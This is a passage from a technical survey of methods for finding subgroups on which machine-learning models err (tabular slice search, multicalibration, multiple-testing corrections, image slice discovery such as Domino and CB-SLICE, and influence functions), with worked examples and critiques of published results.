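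Debelak simulated essay grades with five yes-or-no attributes, one of which shifted the grader's average error for half of the essays. Debelak then compared the "fluctuation test" with SliceLine and with a simpler version of FairTree, which shuffles group membership and compares average losses. The table shows how often each method reported any attribute.

| Essays, shift in grade | Fluctuation test | Shuffling test | SliceLine, α = 0.6 | SliceLine, α = 0.9 |
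| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100, none | 2.0% | 4.4% | 0% | 94.3% |
| 500, none | 3.1% | 4.0% | 0% | 25.6% |
| 500, 0.2 | 93.5% | 9.0% | 0% | 33.9% |
| 1,000, none | 4.6% | 3.2% | 0% | 3.2% |
| 1,000, 0.2 | 100% | 17.4% | 0% | 13.8% |

The fluctuation test is clearly the best here, but the comparison puts SliceLine at a disadvantage because SliceLine ranks subgroups and does not test significance. With α = 0.6, its formula gives a subgroup that makes up half of the data a score above zero only if the subgroup's error is more than five times that of the other half. No simulated group came near that. With α = 0.9, such a subgroup needs an error only 11% above average, which happens very often by chance among 100 essays.

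The fluctuation test also benefits from using signed errors. Before rounding, a shift of 0.2 raises the average squared error only from 0.25 to 0.29, which probably explains why the shuffling test detected so little.

With 500 essays and a shift of 0.25, the fluctuation test detected a problem 91% of the time when it affected 100 essays, but only 32% of the time when it affected 50. The test also performed poorly when the attributes were related. In one simulation, the grader penalized a topic that girls and boys chose at different rates, and FairTree identified the topic as the cause in 66% of cases.

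On census data, Debelak altered a model's predictions for people under 25 and for those working more than 55 hours a week. FairTree detected both changes and ignored a randomly shuffled attribute. The fluctuation test reported both systematic error and spread for each group, although each group had only one of the two. When he grouped ages into ten-year bins and hours into ten-hour bins, FairTree put the age cutoff at 35 instead of 25, and SliceLine missed both altered groups and reported men as a high-error subgroup.

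FairTree can miss a subgroup defined by a combination of attributes when no single attribute shows a difference in error, and these simulations don't test that case. It chooses each split by looking at one attribute at a time, so in Kearns and colleagues' example it would find no difference by race or by sex and would stop without splitting. One simulation did include a combination, a penalty only for boys writing on one topic, and FairTree always found it. But in that simulation, boys as a whole and the topic as a whole also had worse average errors, so FairTree could start by splitting on either one. Slice Finder's main search and SliceLine go on to try combinations even when single attributes show no difference, though SliceLine may prune them.

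### Audits that correct the predictor

An audit can feed its findings straight back into the scores. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced multicalibration in 2017, a condition that requires a score to be calibrated within every subgroup in a large, overlapping collection:

P(Y = 1 given score = v and the person is in S) ≈ v, for every score v and every subgroup S

To meet this condition, an algorithm searches for a subgroup and a score where it fails, changes that score to the true average outcome for those people, and searches again. Suppose the hospital system gives every pacemaker patient a score of 0.9, but only 40% of them have an enlarged heart. The algorithm finds the gap of 0.5 and lowers their scores to 0.4.

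The process eventually ends, even though correcting one subgroup can increase the error in another that overlaps with it. Each correction reduces the average squared error by the subgroup's share of the population times the square of the gap. Here the reduction is 0.02 × 0.5² = 0.005. The squared error starts at no more than 1 and can't go below 0, so there can be at most 200 corrections of this size. According to Kearns and colleagues, the procedure runs in polynomial time if the search step does, so the hardness of the search is still a problem.

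Multicalibration is a strong guarantee about what a score means, but it doesn't equalize error rates. After this correction, the pacemaker patients still all have the same score.

Kearns and colleagues built a similar loop for false positive rates. An auditor finds the subgroup with the largest weighted gap, a learner retrains with a penalty for that gap, and the final predictor picks at random among the classifiers from all rounds. They tried it on predicting which of 1,994 American communities had high rates of violent crime, with 18 protected attributes, mostly about race. Error rose from about 12% with a weighted gap of 0.025 to about 21% with no gap. Always predicting low crime gives an error of 30%. A weighted gap of 0.025 could mean a 25-point difference in false positive rate for a tenth of the population. They trained and evaluated on the same data, so these figures may be optimistic.

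### Subgroups that look bad by chance

Suppose a model has a true error rate of 10% for everyone, so no bad subgroup exists. A tester has 10,000 cases with the ten five-valued attributes from before. There are 15,000 subgroups with exactly three conditions. If the values are evenly spread, each subgroup contains about 80 cases and should have about 8 errors.

The chance that a given subgroup has at least 16 errors in its 80 cases, an error rate of 20% and twice the true rate, is 0.53%, so about 80 of the 15,000 subgroups would have that many. An ordinary significance test at the 5% level would report the roughly 400 subgroups with 14 or more errors. The worst would probably have around 20 errors, an error rate of 25%. Each reported subgroup would have a readable description, such as "women aged 30 to 40 in the north", and someone could easily think of a reason for its high error rate.

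One remedy is to search half of the data and check the findings on the other half. If the tester checks those 80 subgroups on 10,000 new cases, each again has a 0.53% chance of showing at least 16 errors, so fewer than one should pass on average. But the check can also miss real problems, since a subgroup with a true error rate of 20% would pass only a little more than half of the time.

Another is to require stronger evidence as the number of tests grows. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. In the example, this raises the threshold to 23 errors out of 80, which a subgroup with a true error rate of 25% would reach only about a quarter of the time. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict, because it limits the expected share of false findings among those reported to a chosen level q. It sorts the p-values of the L tests from smallest to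 largest, finds the largest rank r whose p-value is at most q × r / L, and reports the first r findings. With q = 0.10, about one in ten reported findings should be false on average.

Slice Finder uses a third method, α-investing, because the number of tests isn't known in advance. The method starts with a set amount of permitted error, uses some for each test and adds more after each discovery. But Slice Finder tests only subgroups that pass the effect-size threshold, and α-investing doesn't account for the thousands that fail. In the example, a subgroup with 20 errors has an effect size of 0.40 and a p-value of about 0.001. On average, one or two of the 15,000 subgroups would have that many errors by chance. With a threshold of 0.4, Slice Finder would test only those and report them. Filtering by effect size on separate data would avoid this.

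Simultaneous guarantees let an auditor choose the worst subgroup after seeing the results. Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, note that Cherian and Candès (2024) obtain them for fairness audits with the bootstrap, which resamples the data many times to estimate how much results vary. Generally, this approach records the largest deviation across all subgroups in each resample, then sets a margin that covers it 95% of the time. Every subgroup gets a margin this wide, so the statements about all of them hold together with 95% confidence, but small differences rarely exceed the margin.

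Repantis and colleagues propose a different check, called JANUS, which compares real subgroups with fake ones. It takes a property such as "long question" and shuffles its yes and no labels among the test cases, which makes a "decoy" of the same size that has nothing to do with the errors. With L real properties and K decoys, it estimates the share of false findings at a threshold τ as

(L / K) × (decoys with a difference of at least τ) / (real properties with a difference of at least τ)

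JANUS uses the lowest threshold that keeps this at or below 10%. It then checks the remaining properties on held-out cases, where the difference must have the same direction and be at least 10 points.

JANUS was tested on a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which had to look up codes in linked tables. The model failed on 65% of questions that needed a long chain of lookups and 7.5% of the others. JANUS confirmed the link between long chains and failure, along with five other properties, four of which also involved long chains. It confirmed no properties on two public benchmarks. In one of these, however, SliceLine found subgroups with error rates of up to 93%, compared with 51% overall. In a separate analysis of that benchmark, the one property that beat the decoys had a difference of 36 points in the first half of the data and 5 points in the second.

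The decoys did no better than the standard method, Benjamini–Hochberg, which at the 10% level selected the same six properties and also found nothing on the benchmarks. When Repantis and colleagues shuffled the errors so that every finding had to be false, JANUS still confirmed at least one property in 8.5% of runs with one benchmark's properties, compared with 1.4% for Benjamini–Hochberg. Using 1,000 decoys instead of 100 cut JANUS's rate to 3.7%. For a fixed list of properties, Benjamini–Hochberg seems the better choice.

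The audits were also too small to rule out a problem. In simulations with the same sample sizes (115 to 160 cases), JANUS confirmed a true 15-point difference less than 10% of the time. The difference had to be about 37 points in two of the three set-ups and 47 in the third for JANUS to have an 80% chance of confirming it.

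## Finding subgroups that no one has labelled in images and text

Searching a table can reveal a high-error subgroup only if the table has columns that describe it. If nobody has recorded which X-rays show a pacemaker, the search can't identify "pacemaker patients" as a subgroup, however badly the model does on them. Researchers have tried two solutions. Some look for groups of similar inputs that the model gets wrong, then work out what the members have in common. Others use a second model to create the missing columns, for example by tagging everything visible in each photo, and then search those. Both approaches are called slice discovery.

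### Domino

Many later papers compare themselves with a method that Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, introduced. It has three steps:

1. Embed: run every image through CLIP, a model trained on pictures with their captions. CLIP turns an image or a phrase into a list of numbers (an embedding), and gives similar lists to a picture and a phrase that describes it.
2. Group: sort the images into groups that look alike and that the model gets wrong in the same way.
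3. Name: find the phrase whose embedding best matches what is distinctive about each group.

The second step uses a mixture model, which treats the data as a blend of groups and gives each image a probability of belonging to each one. Domino looks for the groups that maximize

Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(j) · P(zᵢ given j) · P(yᵢ given j)^γ · P(ŷᵢ given j)^γ

where P(j) is the share of images in group j, zᵢ is the embedding of image i, yᵢ is its true label and ŷᵢ is the model's prediction. Within each group, the embeddings follow a bell-shaped distribution around a centre. The exponent γ sets how much labels and predictions count relative to appearance.

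Suppose an X-ray shows a normal heart, but the system flags it as abnormal. The image could belong to either of two equally large groups. In group A, 60% of hearts are normal and the system flags every image. In group B, 90% are normal and the system flags 5% of those. An image that looks like this one is ten times as likely in B as in A. With γ = 0, only appearance counts, so the image is ten times as likely to belong to B. With γ = 1, A scores 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 and B scores 10 × 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.45, so A is slightly more likely. With γ = 2, A is about 18 times as likely. A high γ therefore produces groups whose members share the same kind of error but may look nothing alike.

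To name a group, Domino averages the embeddings of its members and subtracts the average embedding of the group's most common class. It then picks the phrase whose embedding has the largest dot product with the result. For a group of pacemaker X-rays, the subtraction should remove what X-rays of that class have in common and leave the pacemaker.

*An Introduction to Slice Discovery with Domino*, by Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, includes a demonstration in which a standard image classifier was used to detect cars. The classifier made 155 mistakes on 50,000 photos, and they were too varied for a person to see a pattern easily. Domino's groups included car interiors, vintage trucks and police vehicles, as well as one whose members had nothing obvious in common.

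### How often Domino finds a planted subgroup

Eyuboglu and colleagues measured the miss rate on 1,235 test cases they built from photos, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity, each with at least one subgroup on which a model was known to do badly. They made some subgroups rare in the training data, gave others wrong labels, and created others by making the label correlate with another feature that the model could use as a shortcut. In one case, they selected celebrity photos so that people with neckties usually wore glasses. The necktie detector trained on these photos was correct for 99.1% of people without a tie, but for only 51.9% of people without a tie who wore glasses. Domino found this subgroup, and the ten most typical members of the group it identified all wore glasses and no tie.

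The usual score in this field is precision at 10, the share of a discovered group's ten most typical members that belong to the planted subgroup. Eyuboglu and colleagues report that Domino identified 36% of the planted subgroups across all test cases, while earlier methods identified no more than 23%. In photos, Domino's first choice of name for a subgroup was right (or a synonym) for 35% to 41% of subgroups, depending on the type of fault, and the right name was among its top ten for 49% to 57%.

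Domino missed nearly two thirds of the subgroups, so an audit in which it finds nothing is weak evidence that a model is sound. In some of these misses, Domino may have found a fault that nobody planted, because trained models can have other faults. The researchers therefore also simulated predictions with the remaining errors scattered at random, so that the planted subgroup was probably the only one to find.

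Domino's mixture model also did worse than a trivial method on shortcuts in photos, the fault of most interest here. The trivial method groups images only by true label and predicted label, so all false alarms go together. This works because a strong shortcut causes most of the errors of a given type. In the necktie example, most false alarms would be people with glasses, so grouping the false alarms nearly isolates that subgroup. The trivial method did much worse on rare and mislabelled subgroups.

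### Other searches for regions of error

Domino divides all the data into groups. The method in d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2022), in *The Spotlight*, instead looks for one region at a time in which the model's average loss is as high as possible. It uses the model's own last hidden layer in place of CLIP, and gives each input a weight that falls with its distance from a centre μ:

kᵢ = max(1 − τ‖xᵢ − μ‖², 0)

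Here xᵢ is the input's position in that layer and τ controls the width of the region. The method adjusts μ and τ to maximize the weighted average loss, while keeping the total weight above a minimum so that the region can't shrink to a handful of high-loss inputs. It then reduces the losses inside the region and searches again.

Spotlight also works on text. The researchers applied it to a model that had learned only from English to classify Amazon reviews as positive or negative. The first region it found consisted of Spanish reviews, which the model consistently classified as negative. Reading the reviews with the highest loss would not have revealed this, because almost all of those were mislabelled reviews, such as complaints with four- or five-star ratings. The researchers couldn't easily see the pattern by reading the reviews in the region either, so they listed the words that were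 unusually common there.

D'Eon and colleagues then planted errors by scrambling the labels of one kind of object, such as Chihuahuas, which made up 50 of 3,000 photos. Over 600 runs, Spotlight's F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) tended to be around 0.7. The Domino paper had found that Spotlight did poorly, but d'Eon and colleagues suspect that its settings in that test were unsuitable. They do expect Spotlight to have trouble when a model relies on a shortcut. For example, a model that tells land birds from water birds by the background will mostly represent backgrounds, so searching its hidden layer may not separate the two kinds of bird.

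Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022), in *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, look for a direction in embedding space instead of a region. For each class, they train a linear classifier on CLIP embeddings to predict whether the original model will be right or wrong. The direction perpendicular to this classifier's decision boundary runs from easy cases to hard ones. How well the classifier predicts errors on held-out images also indicates how systematic those errors are, which the other methods don't measure as directly.

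They tested this on a model trained mostly on old men and young women to judge whether faces were old or young. Old women and young men made up 33% of the images but 89% of the ones the method flagged as likely errors. In another test, they removed most of the training images of one kind of object from each of 20 classes, such as beavers from "aquatic mammals". The method's top caption named that kind in 80% of the classes. This test was easier than Domino's because the method chose from only five captions instead of thousands.

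A single direction per class can't describe several unrelated failures. In the full set of aquatic mammals, for example, a model was right for 34% of beavers and 37% of whales, against 54.6% for the class as a whole. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Discover and Mitigate Multiple Biased Subgroups in Image Classifiers*, propose DIM (decomposition, interpretation and mitigation) for such cases. It looks for a direction w among the CLIP embeddings x and a direction h among measures z of the model's behaviour, such as its loss and whether it was right, so as to maximize the average of

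(w · x) × (h · z)

DIM first finds a pair of directions that links a visual property to a pattern in the model's behaviour. It then subtracts what this pair explains and repeats the search on the remainder. Finally, it assigns each image to its strongest direction and reports the groups with the lowest accuracy.

Zhang and colleagues scored the methods by the cosine similarity between the directions they found and the true subgroups. On 20 classes with five subgroups each, DIM scored 22.97, Domino 12.20 and the single-direction method 3.06. A cosine can't exceed 1, so these scores must be scaled, probably by 100, which means even DIM's directions match the subgroups only loosely. When the researchers gave DIM the true subgroups to guide its search, its score fell slightly, to 22.03. Most of the remaining mismatch therefore seems to come from the embeddings or the linear method rather than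 from a lack of information about the model's errors.

To repair a model, a developer can add training images that resemble the DIM groups where it performs worst, or use DIM's groups as the group labels that some retraining methods require. An image can belong partly to several groups, which suits photos with more than one unusual feature.

### Making the shortcut stronger first

A large network can memorize the exceptions to a shortcut, so they no longer show up as errors in the training data. *FACTS*, by Yenamandra, Ramesh and colleagues, avoids this by first training a cruder model with a heavy penalty on large weights, λ‖W‖². The penalty lets the model fit only a simple rule, which will often be the shortcut. *FACTS* chooses the λ for which the model's confidence in the right answer varies most within each class, a sign that the model has split the class into cases that follow the shortcut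 and cases that don't. A mixture model much like Domino's then groups the images of each class by their CLIP embeddings and the crude model's output scores.

The first stage had a large effect. On one dataset, the accuracy gap between training images that followed the shortcut and those that didn't was 0.1 points for an ordinary model and 23 points for the crude model. Grouping by the crude model's output scores alone gave a precision at 10 of 0.58, compared with 0.38 for CLIP embeddings alone and 0.62 for both together.

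But FACTS finds the exceptions to a shortcut that the crude model relies on, and the model in use may not rely on the same one. A developer still has to measure how the model in use performs on each group. FACTS also assumes that no image contains more than one shortcut, which would often be false for X-rays with drains, wires and text labels.

### Starting from words

Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2024) argue in *PRIME* that groups of nearby embeddings often don't correspond to anything a person could name. Using celebrity photos labelled with 40 attributes, they compared pairs that shared at least five attributes with pairs picked at random. In 34% of comparisons, the pair with shared attributes was further apart in CLIP's embedding space. A planted subgroup defined by shared attributes would then be scattered, and any cluster around it would include irrelevant images.

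PRIME first uses a tagging model to list what is in each image, then searches all combinations of up to about four tags. It reports a combination if enough images have it, the classifier's accuracy on those images is far below the class average, and removing any one tag would noticeably raise that accuracy. The tags turn the images into a table, which PRIME searches much as Slice Finder would. On 88,400 images in 17 classes, it found 132 failure modes in under five minutes.

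For example, a classifier was right for 86% of ape images overall but 42% of those with the tags "hang", "black" and "branch". On new images, accuracy was 41% with all three tags, compared with 55% to 56% for pairs of these tags and 69% to 73% for single tags. Across the dataset, accuracy on new images fell by an average of 27 points for the three-tag groups, so the search had found more than chance patterns. However, PRIME's main tests measure how well its descriptions fit the images, not how often it recovers a planted subgroup. It also can't find anything the tagging model doesn't recognize, which limits its use on medical images.

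Tags also capture relations between objects poorly. The tags "bicycle" and "person" are the same whether the bicycle is behind the person or beside them. In LADDER, a method from 2025, a language model writes hypotheses about the errors as sentences, which LADDER can then test on images. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to models that locate objects in images. A language model uses general knowledge and descriptions of sample images to form hypotheses about likely difficulties. A second model, which can process images, then answers whether each hypothesis fits each object, and the score is the probability of "yes" relative to "no". GH-ESD keeps a hypothesis if errors become more common as this score rises.

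The rule uses the steepest rise in any stretch of the data, which could easily be noise because a stretch can contain as few as five objects. A stricter version, based on rank correlation with a correction for multiple tests, worked about as well.

Zhang and colleagues tested GH-ESD on errors that real detectors made in about 12,000 images. Experts defined 21 failure patterns for detection, such as dumpsters that look like trucks, and annotators spent 1,500 hours marking errors for detection and a related task. GH-ESD reached a precision at 10 of 0.73, compared with 0.63 for the best tag-based method. Before the test, the researchers replaced every prediction outside the defined patterns with the right answer, which removed the scattered mistakes that make real failure modes hard to see. Hypotheses based only on a language model's general knowledge scored 0.62, while those based only on the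 images scored 0.21. Much of the success therefore came from the language model's guesses about what is usually difficult, which may help less with a fault specific to one hospital's data.

### Concepts inside the model

All the names so far come from a separate model, which may describe a group correctly without identifying what the original model relied on. Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, avoid this by working with concept bottleneck models. Such a model first predicts named concepts, such as "black wing" or "water background", and then predicts the class from those concepts alone. CB-SLICE takes the misclassified images and scores how much each concept matters to the prediction:

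T = (1 − c) · D(ŷ with the concept off, ŷ) + c · D(ŷ with the concept on, ŷ)

Here c is the probability the model gives to the concept, ŷ is its original prediction and D measures how far the prediction moves. The method groups the errors by the concepts with the highest scores. It then names each group after the concepts that would most change an image's membership if switched on or off.

On Waterbirds, a standard test in which researchers pasted birds onto land or water backgrounds, CB-SLICE's precision at 10 was 0.78 or 0.83, depending on how the model was trained. Domino scored 0.72 and 0.62 on the same models. Spotlight scored no more than 0.25 on any of the four datasets, which fits d'Eon and colleagues' warning about shortcuts. CB-SLICE had an important advantage because the concepts it could choose from included the planted shortcuts, such as the background. The test doesn't measure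 how well it would find a shortcut that nobody had thought to include as a concept.

CB-SLICE's explanations can still show that a shortcut is only part of the reason for an error. In one group, the model mistook land birds for water birds partly because it classified them as medium-sized, and about 94% of the medium-sized birds in the data were water birds. The background alone did not explain the errors, because the model was right for about 80% of all land birds on water. CB-SLICE also separates two causes of error that need different fixes. If the model predicted a concept wrongly, it needs better training on that concept. If it predicted every concept correctly but still chose the wrong class, that combination of concepts was probably rare in the training data, and more examples of it should help.

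### Scores and repairs

Zhang and colleagues compare several methods on the same three datasets. Their figures for the first three methods match those in the FACTS paper, so they probably took them from there. In CelebA, the task is to recognize blond hair, and the training data contain few blond men. In NICO++, each of six kinds of object appears mostly in one setting, such as grass or water, and the exceptions form 30 subgroups. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the subgroup where the model does worst, measured here after a repair that used the discovered groups.

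| Method | Precision at 10: Waterbirds | CelebA | NICO++ (95% in one setting) | Worst-group accuracy after repair: Waterbirds | CelebA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Failure directions | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.19 | – | – |
| Domino | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.27 | 0.898 | 0.827 |
| FACTS | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.889 | 0.600 |
| LADDER | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.54 | 0.896 | 0.878 |
| GH-ESD | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.904 | 0.882 |

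Domino's perfect score on Waterbirds is well above the 0.53 to 0.72 that Konforti and colleagues found on a dataset of the same name. They rebuilt the validation data to contain the same shortcut as the training data, as it would if a developer had just set some cases aside. They also chose the number of groups differently. A high score on a balanced validation set may therefore be weak evidence of how well a method will do on data in which the exceptions are rare.

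Precision at 10 is also based on the best match among all the groups a method reports. If a tenth of the images in a class belong to the planted subgroup and a method returns 36 random groups of ten images, the best group will usually contain at least three members of the subgroup, for a score of 0.3 or more. The score doesn't account for the irrelevant groups a person would have to look through, or the members of the subgroup that the method missed. Yenamandra and colleagues report that on NICO++, FACTS recovered only 34% of the members of each planted subgroup on average, compared with 15% for Domino.

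FACTS and Domino found the blond men equally well by precision at 10, but worst-group accuracy after repair was 60% with FACTS and 83% with Domino. The repair used the discovered groups to sort a larger set of images, so finding ten good examples was not enough. On Waterbirds, the differences between the four methods were within the variation between runs. LADDER's own repair, which trains a classifier for each discovered group and combines their predictions, did about as well as GH-ESD's on both datasets. The comparison doesn't include the unrepaired models, so it ranks the repairs without measuring how much they helped.

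GH-ESD found that detectors often miss a bicycle partly hidden by a person. In the baseline, ordinary further training on bicycle photos raised a detector's average precision for bicycles from 27.2 to 28.6. Giving extra weight to photos of bicycles partly hidden by a person raised it to 33.6.

### Fifteen groups of chest X-rays

None of this shows what such a search finds in real medical data, where nobody knows the right answer. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) expands the team's earlier study of hidden groups in chest X-rays. They trained a model to detect enlarged hearts using a collection of 223,228 images, then applied a version of Domino that leaves out the true labels, so that a hospital could assign new patients to groups before confirming a diagnosis. They formed 15 groups on one set of 22,263 images and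 measured the model's performance on another 22,281, which guards against groups that look bad only by chance.

Accuracy ranged from 0.61 to 0.92 across the discovered groups, and from 0.80 to 0.94 across groups defined by recorded attributes. Accuracy differed significantly from the rest of the data in 11 of the 15 discovered groups and in 8 of the 17 defined by recorded attributes. To describe the discovered groups, the researchers checked which recorded attributes were unusually common in each. The angle of the X-ray and the presence of medical devices distinguished the groups more than sex, ethnicity and other illnesses did. The table gives some of the results.

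| Group | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All patients | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| Recorded: over 60 | 0.84 | 0.45 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Recorded: morbidly obese | 0.81 | 0.47 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Recorded: Black | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| A5: positive predictions | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.67 |
| A10: pacemakers, positive predictions | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
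| A0: men with high body mass index | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.77 |

(Specificity is the share of healthy patients whom the system clears, or 1 minus the false positive rate.)

Bissoto and colleagues correctly argue that differences in how common the disease is can't explain these gaps, because sensitivity, specificity and AUC don't depend on it. However, the method forms its groups partly from the model's own predictions, which affects all three measures. If a group contained only patients whom the system flagged, its sensitivity would be 100% and its specificity 0%, whatever the patients were like, and its accuracy would equal the system's precision. The overall figures in the table imply a precision of about 58%. Group A5 has a sensitivity of 98%, a specificity of 2% and an accuracy of 61%, which is close to the result for a group of all the flagged X-rays.

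A second run, which replaced CLIP with a version trained on biomedical images, supports this reading. Many groups changed in character, but the method again produced a group of positive predictions, with an accuracy of 0.61 and an AUC of 0.67, as expected if the predictions and not the images define it. A5 was also the only group in the main run with a significantly different AUC, but AUC tends to be lower in such a group anyway, because its members have similar scores and are harder to rank. The reported accuracy range of 0.61 to 0.92 therefore exaggerates what the method found out about patients. Without A5, the lowest accuracy is 0.76, only slightly below the 0.80 for recorded attributes.

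The same problem affects advice based on the groups. The system detected only 10% of the enlarged hearts in group A0, and Bissoto and colleagues suggest that doctors manually check patients with the group's characteristics, men with a high body mass index. But sensitivity was 47% for all morbidly obese patients and 48% for all men, about the same as for everyone. Bissoto and colleagues also recommend manual checks for older patients because sensitivity was 17% in one group from the second run, but it was 45% for all patients over 60. The system doesn't necessarily fail on a type of patient in general just because that type is common in a group where it does. Anyone acting on a group's description should first measure performance on everyone who fits it.

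Some groups had no adequate description. Group A6 had no strong link to any recorded attribute, and groups A1 and A13 had similar profiles but differed in accuracy by 6 points. These groups might be real failure modes that nobody has recorded, or they might reflect how the method divided the predictions. A radiologist would have to look at the images to find out, and the study doesn't report such a review.

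To test the method on known subgroups, the researchers added a hospital tag and bright vertical lines to X-rays, each in 80% of the positive images and 20% of the negative ones. The method separated all four combinations of tag and lines with little mixing, and the accuracy in each group it found matched the true value. Breaking accuracy down by only one mark missed the largest gaps. The test shows that the method can find strong, visible shortcuts, which are probably the easiest kind to find.

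The pacemaker group is the most convincing discovery. Pacemakers stood out in A10, and a group with the same feature appeared in the second run, where its accuracy was 0.73. Bissoto and colleagues retrained the model with a method that minimizes the error of the worst group, using membership of A10 as the only group label. They tested it on pacemaker cases, using labels they had kept out of training. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, rose from 70.0% to 73.2%.

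Those pacemaker labels covered only 200 test images. Even if all 200 showed a pacemaker and half of the patients had an enlarged heart, the gain would be about six more correct answers, and the margin of error on each percentage would be about 6 points. The researchers give no margin of error for the gain, and they don't compare it with retraining on a random group of the same size or report whether other patients did worse. The model's balanced accuracy on the pacemaker cases was 70.0% before the repair, the same as on all patients, so these cases were not at a disadvantage by the measure used to judge the repair. A10 itself had a slightly above-average AUC, which suggests that the model ranked these patients well enough but flagged too many of them. A higher threshold for the group might have corrected that without retraining.

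## Tracing a group's errors to the training records behind them

The training data is one place to look for why a model treats a group badly. The methods here rank training records by how much removing or changing them, then retraining the model, would reduce the bias against the group as a whole. The planted-fault experiments ranked training images in a similar way, but to help people judge single predictions.

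The direct approach is to delete a record, retrain and measure the bias again. That takes one training run per record, and far more if records contribute to the bias in combination. Most methods therefore estimate the result without retraining.

### Estimating the effect of one record

The usual estimate is the influence function, which statisticians first used to find outliers. Let θ be the model's parameters, L(z, θ) its training loss on record z, B(θ) a measure of bias on test data and n the number of training records. If someone removes z and retrains, then

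change in B ≈ (1/n) · ∇B(θ) · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z, θ)

It is easiest to read from right to left:

- ∇L(z, θ), the gradient of the training loss, is the pull of the record on the parameters. A record that the model fits perfectly has no pull.
- H⁻¹, the inverse Hessian, turns this pull into a movement. H contains the second derivatives of the average loss, which measure how firmly the whole dataset holds the parameters in place. A parameter that depends on few records moves a lot.
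- ∇B(θ), the gradient of the bias measure, is how much the bias changes as each parameter moves.

B has to change smoothly with the model's parameters, but a count of flagged patients stays the same under tiny changes and then jumps. *Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics* (Adebayo, Hall and colleagues, 2023) therefore replaces the false positive rate with the model's average score for people who don't have the outcome.

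### Six wrong labels

Suppose a hospital trains a model on 1,000 X-rays, of which 20 show a pacemaker. Eight of those 20 patients have an enlarged heart, but six of the other 12 are wrongly labeled as having one too. To keep the arithmetic simple, the model's only input is whether there is a pacemaker, and it minimizes ½(score − label)². Its score for pacemaker patients is the share labeled as having an enlarged heart, 14/20 = 0.70, instead of the true share, 8/20 = 0.40. With a threshold of 0.5, the model flags all 20 patients.

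Let B be the average score of pacemaker patients with normal hearts minus the average score of other patients with normal hearts. B rises one for one with the pacemaker score, so ∇B is 1. Only 20 of the 1,000 records affect that score, so H is 0.02 and its inverse is 50. For a pacemaker record labelled "enlarged", the gradient of the loss is 0.7 − 1 = −0.3. The estimated effect of removing one such record is 1/1,000 × 1 × 50 × (−0.3) = −0.015.

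| Change to the training data | Estimated pacemaker score | Score after retraining |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Remove one mislabelled record | 0.685 | 0.684 |
| Remove all six | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Correct all six labels | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Remove all 14 records labelled "enlarged" | 0.49 | 0 |

Correcting the labels on the six bad records fixes the score. Removing the records isn't enough, because it also removes six patients with normal hearts, and the model still flags everyone with a pacemaker.

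The influence estimate is the same for all 14 records labelled "enlarged", because the model can't tell them apart. The ranking narrows 1,000 records to 14 that a radiologist could check, but doesn't identify the six that are wrong. If a program deleted all 14, the estimated score would be 0.49 but the actual score would be 0, and the model would then miss every enlarged heart in the group.

### Where the estimate breaks down

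The table's estimates for removals get worse as more records are removed, because adding up single effects ignores that the remaining records constrain the model less after each removal. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, found that on real datasets the estimated effect of removing a group correlated well with the actual effect, even where the errors were large. An estimate can therefore be good for ranking groups even if it poorly predicts how much bias will disappear. Their theory shows that this correlation isn't guaranteed. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) adds terms for how pairs of records interact.

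The formula also assumes that the training loss has a single lowest point, which is true of logistic regression under mild conditions but not of neural networks. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) reports that the estimates are fairly accurate for shallow networks but often wrong for deeper ones.

More recent work has given influence functions a stronger theoretical basis, but their estimates remain uncertain. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, try to predict how the data affect the whole distribution of models that random choices in training can produce. They show that influence functions follow from this approach without assuming that the training loss has a single lowest point. Any one retrained model may still differ from the estimate. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, retrained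 small language models on controlled splits of their data and found that the "influential" examples were relevant on average but didn't always have the property under study.

### Gopher: describing the records responsible

A list of influential records is hard to interpret if it runs to thousands. Gopher, a system that Pradhan, Zhu and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Interpretable Data-Based Explanations for Fairness Debugging*, looks for short descriptions of training subsets instead. It scores a subset by its responsibility:

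responsibility = (bias before removal − bias after removal) / bias before removal

The search resembles the ones for high-error subgroups in tables:

1. List every single condition, such as "age 45 or over", and drop those that cover too few records (under 5% in the main tests).
2. Estimate each subset's responsibility with influence functions.
3. Combine conditions, keeping a combination only if its responsibility is higher than that of both subsets it came from.
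4. Rank the results by responsibility divided by the subset's share of the data, and skip any that overlap too much with a higher-ranked one.

In step 3, a smaller subset must account for more bias than a larger one that contains it. This is possible because some records in the larger subset may have been reducing the bias.

The table gives some of Gopher's output for German credit records, where the model favoured older people, and for the census income data, where it favoured men. Bias here is the gap between the groups in the rate of favourable predictions. The last column comes from retraining the model.

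| Data and model | Training records removed | Share of records | Bias removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Credit, logistic regression | Women aged 45 or over | 5.0% | 55.2% |
| Credit, logistic regression | Men aged 45 or over who had duly repaid all credits | 6.25% | 35.8% |
| Census, neural network | Divorced or separated women aged 45 or over | 6.27% | 11.0% |

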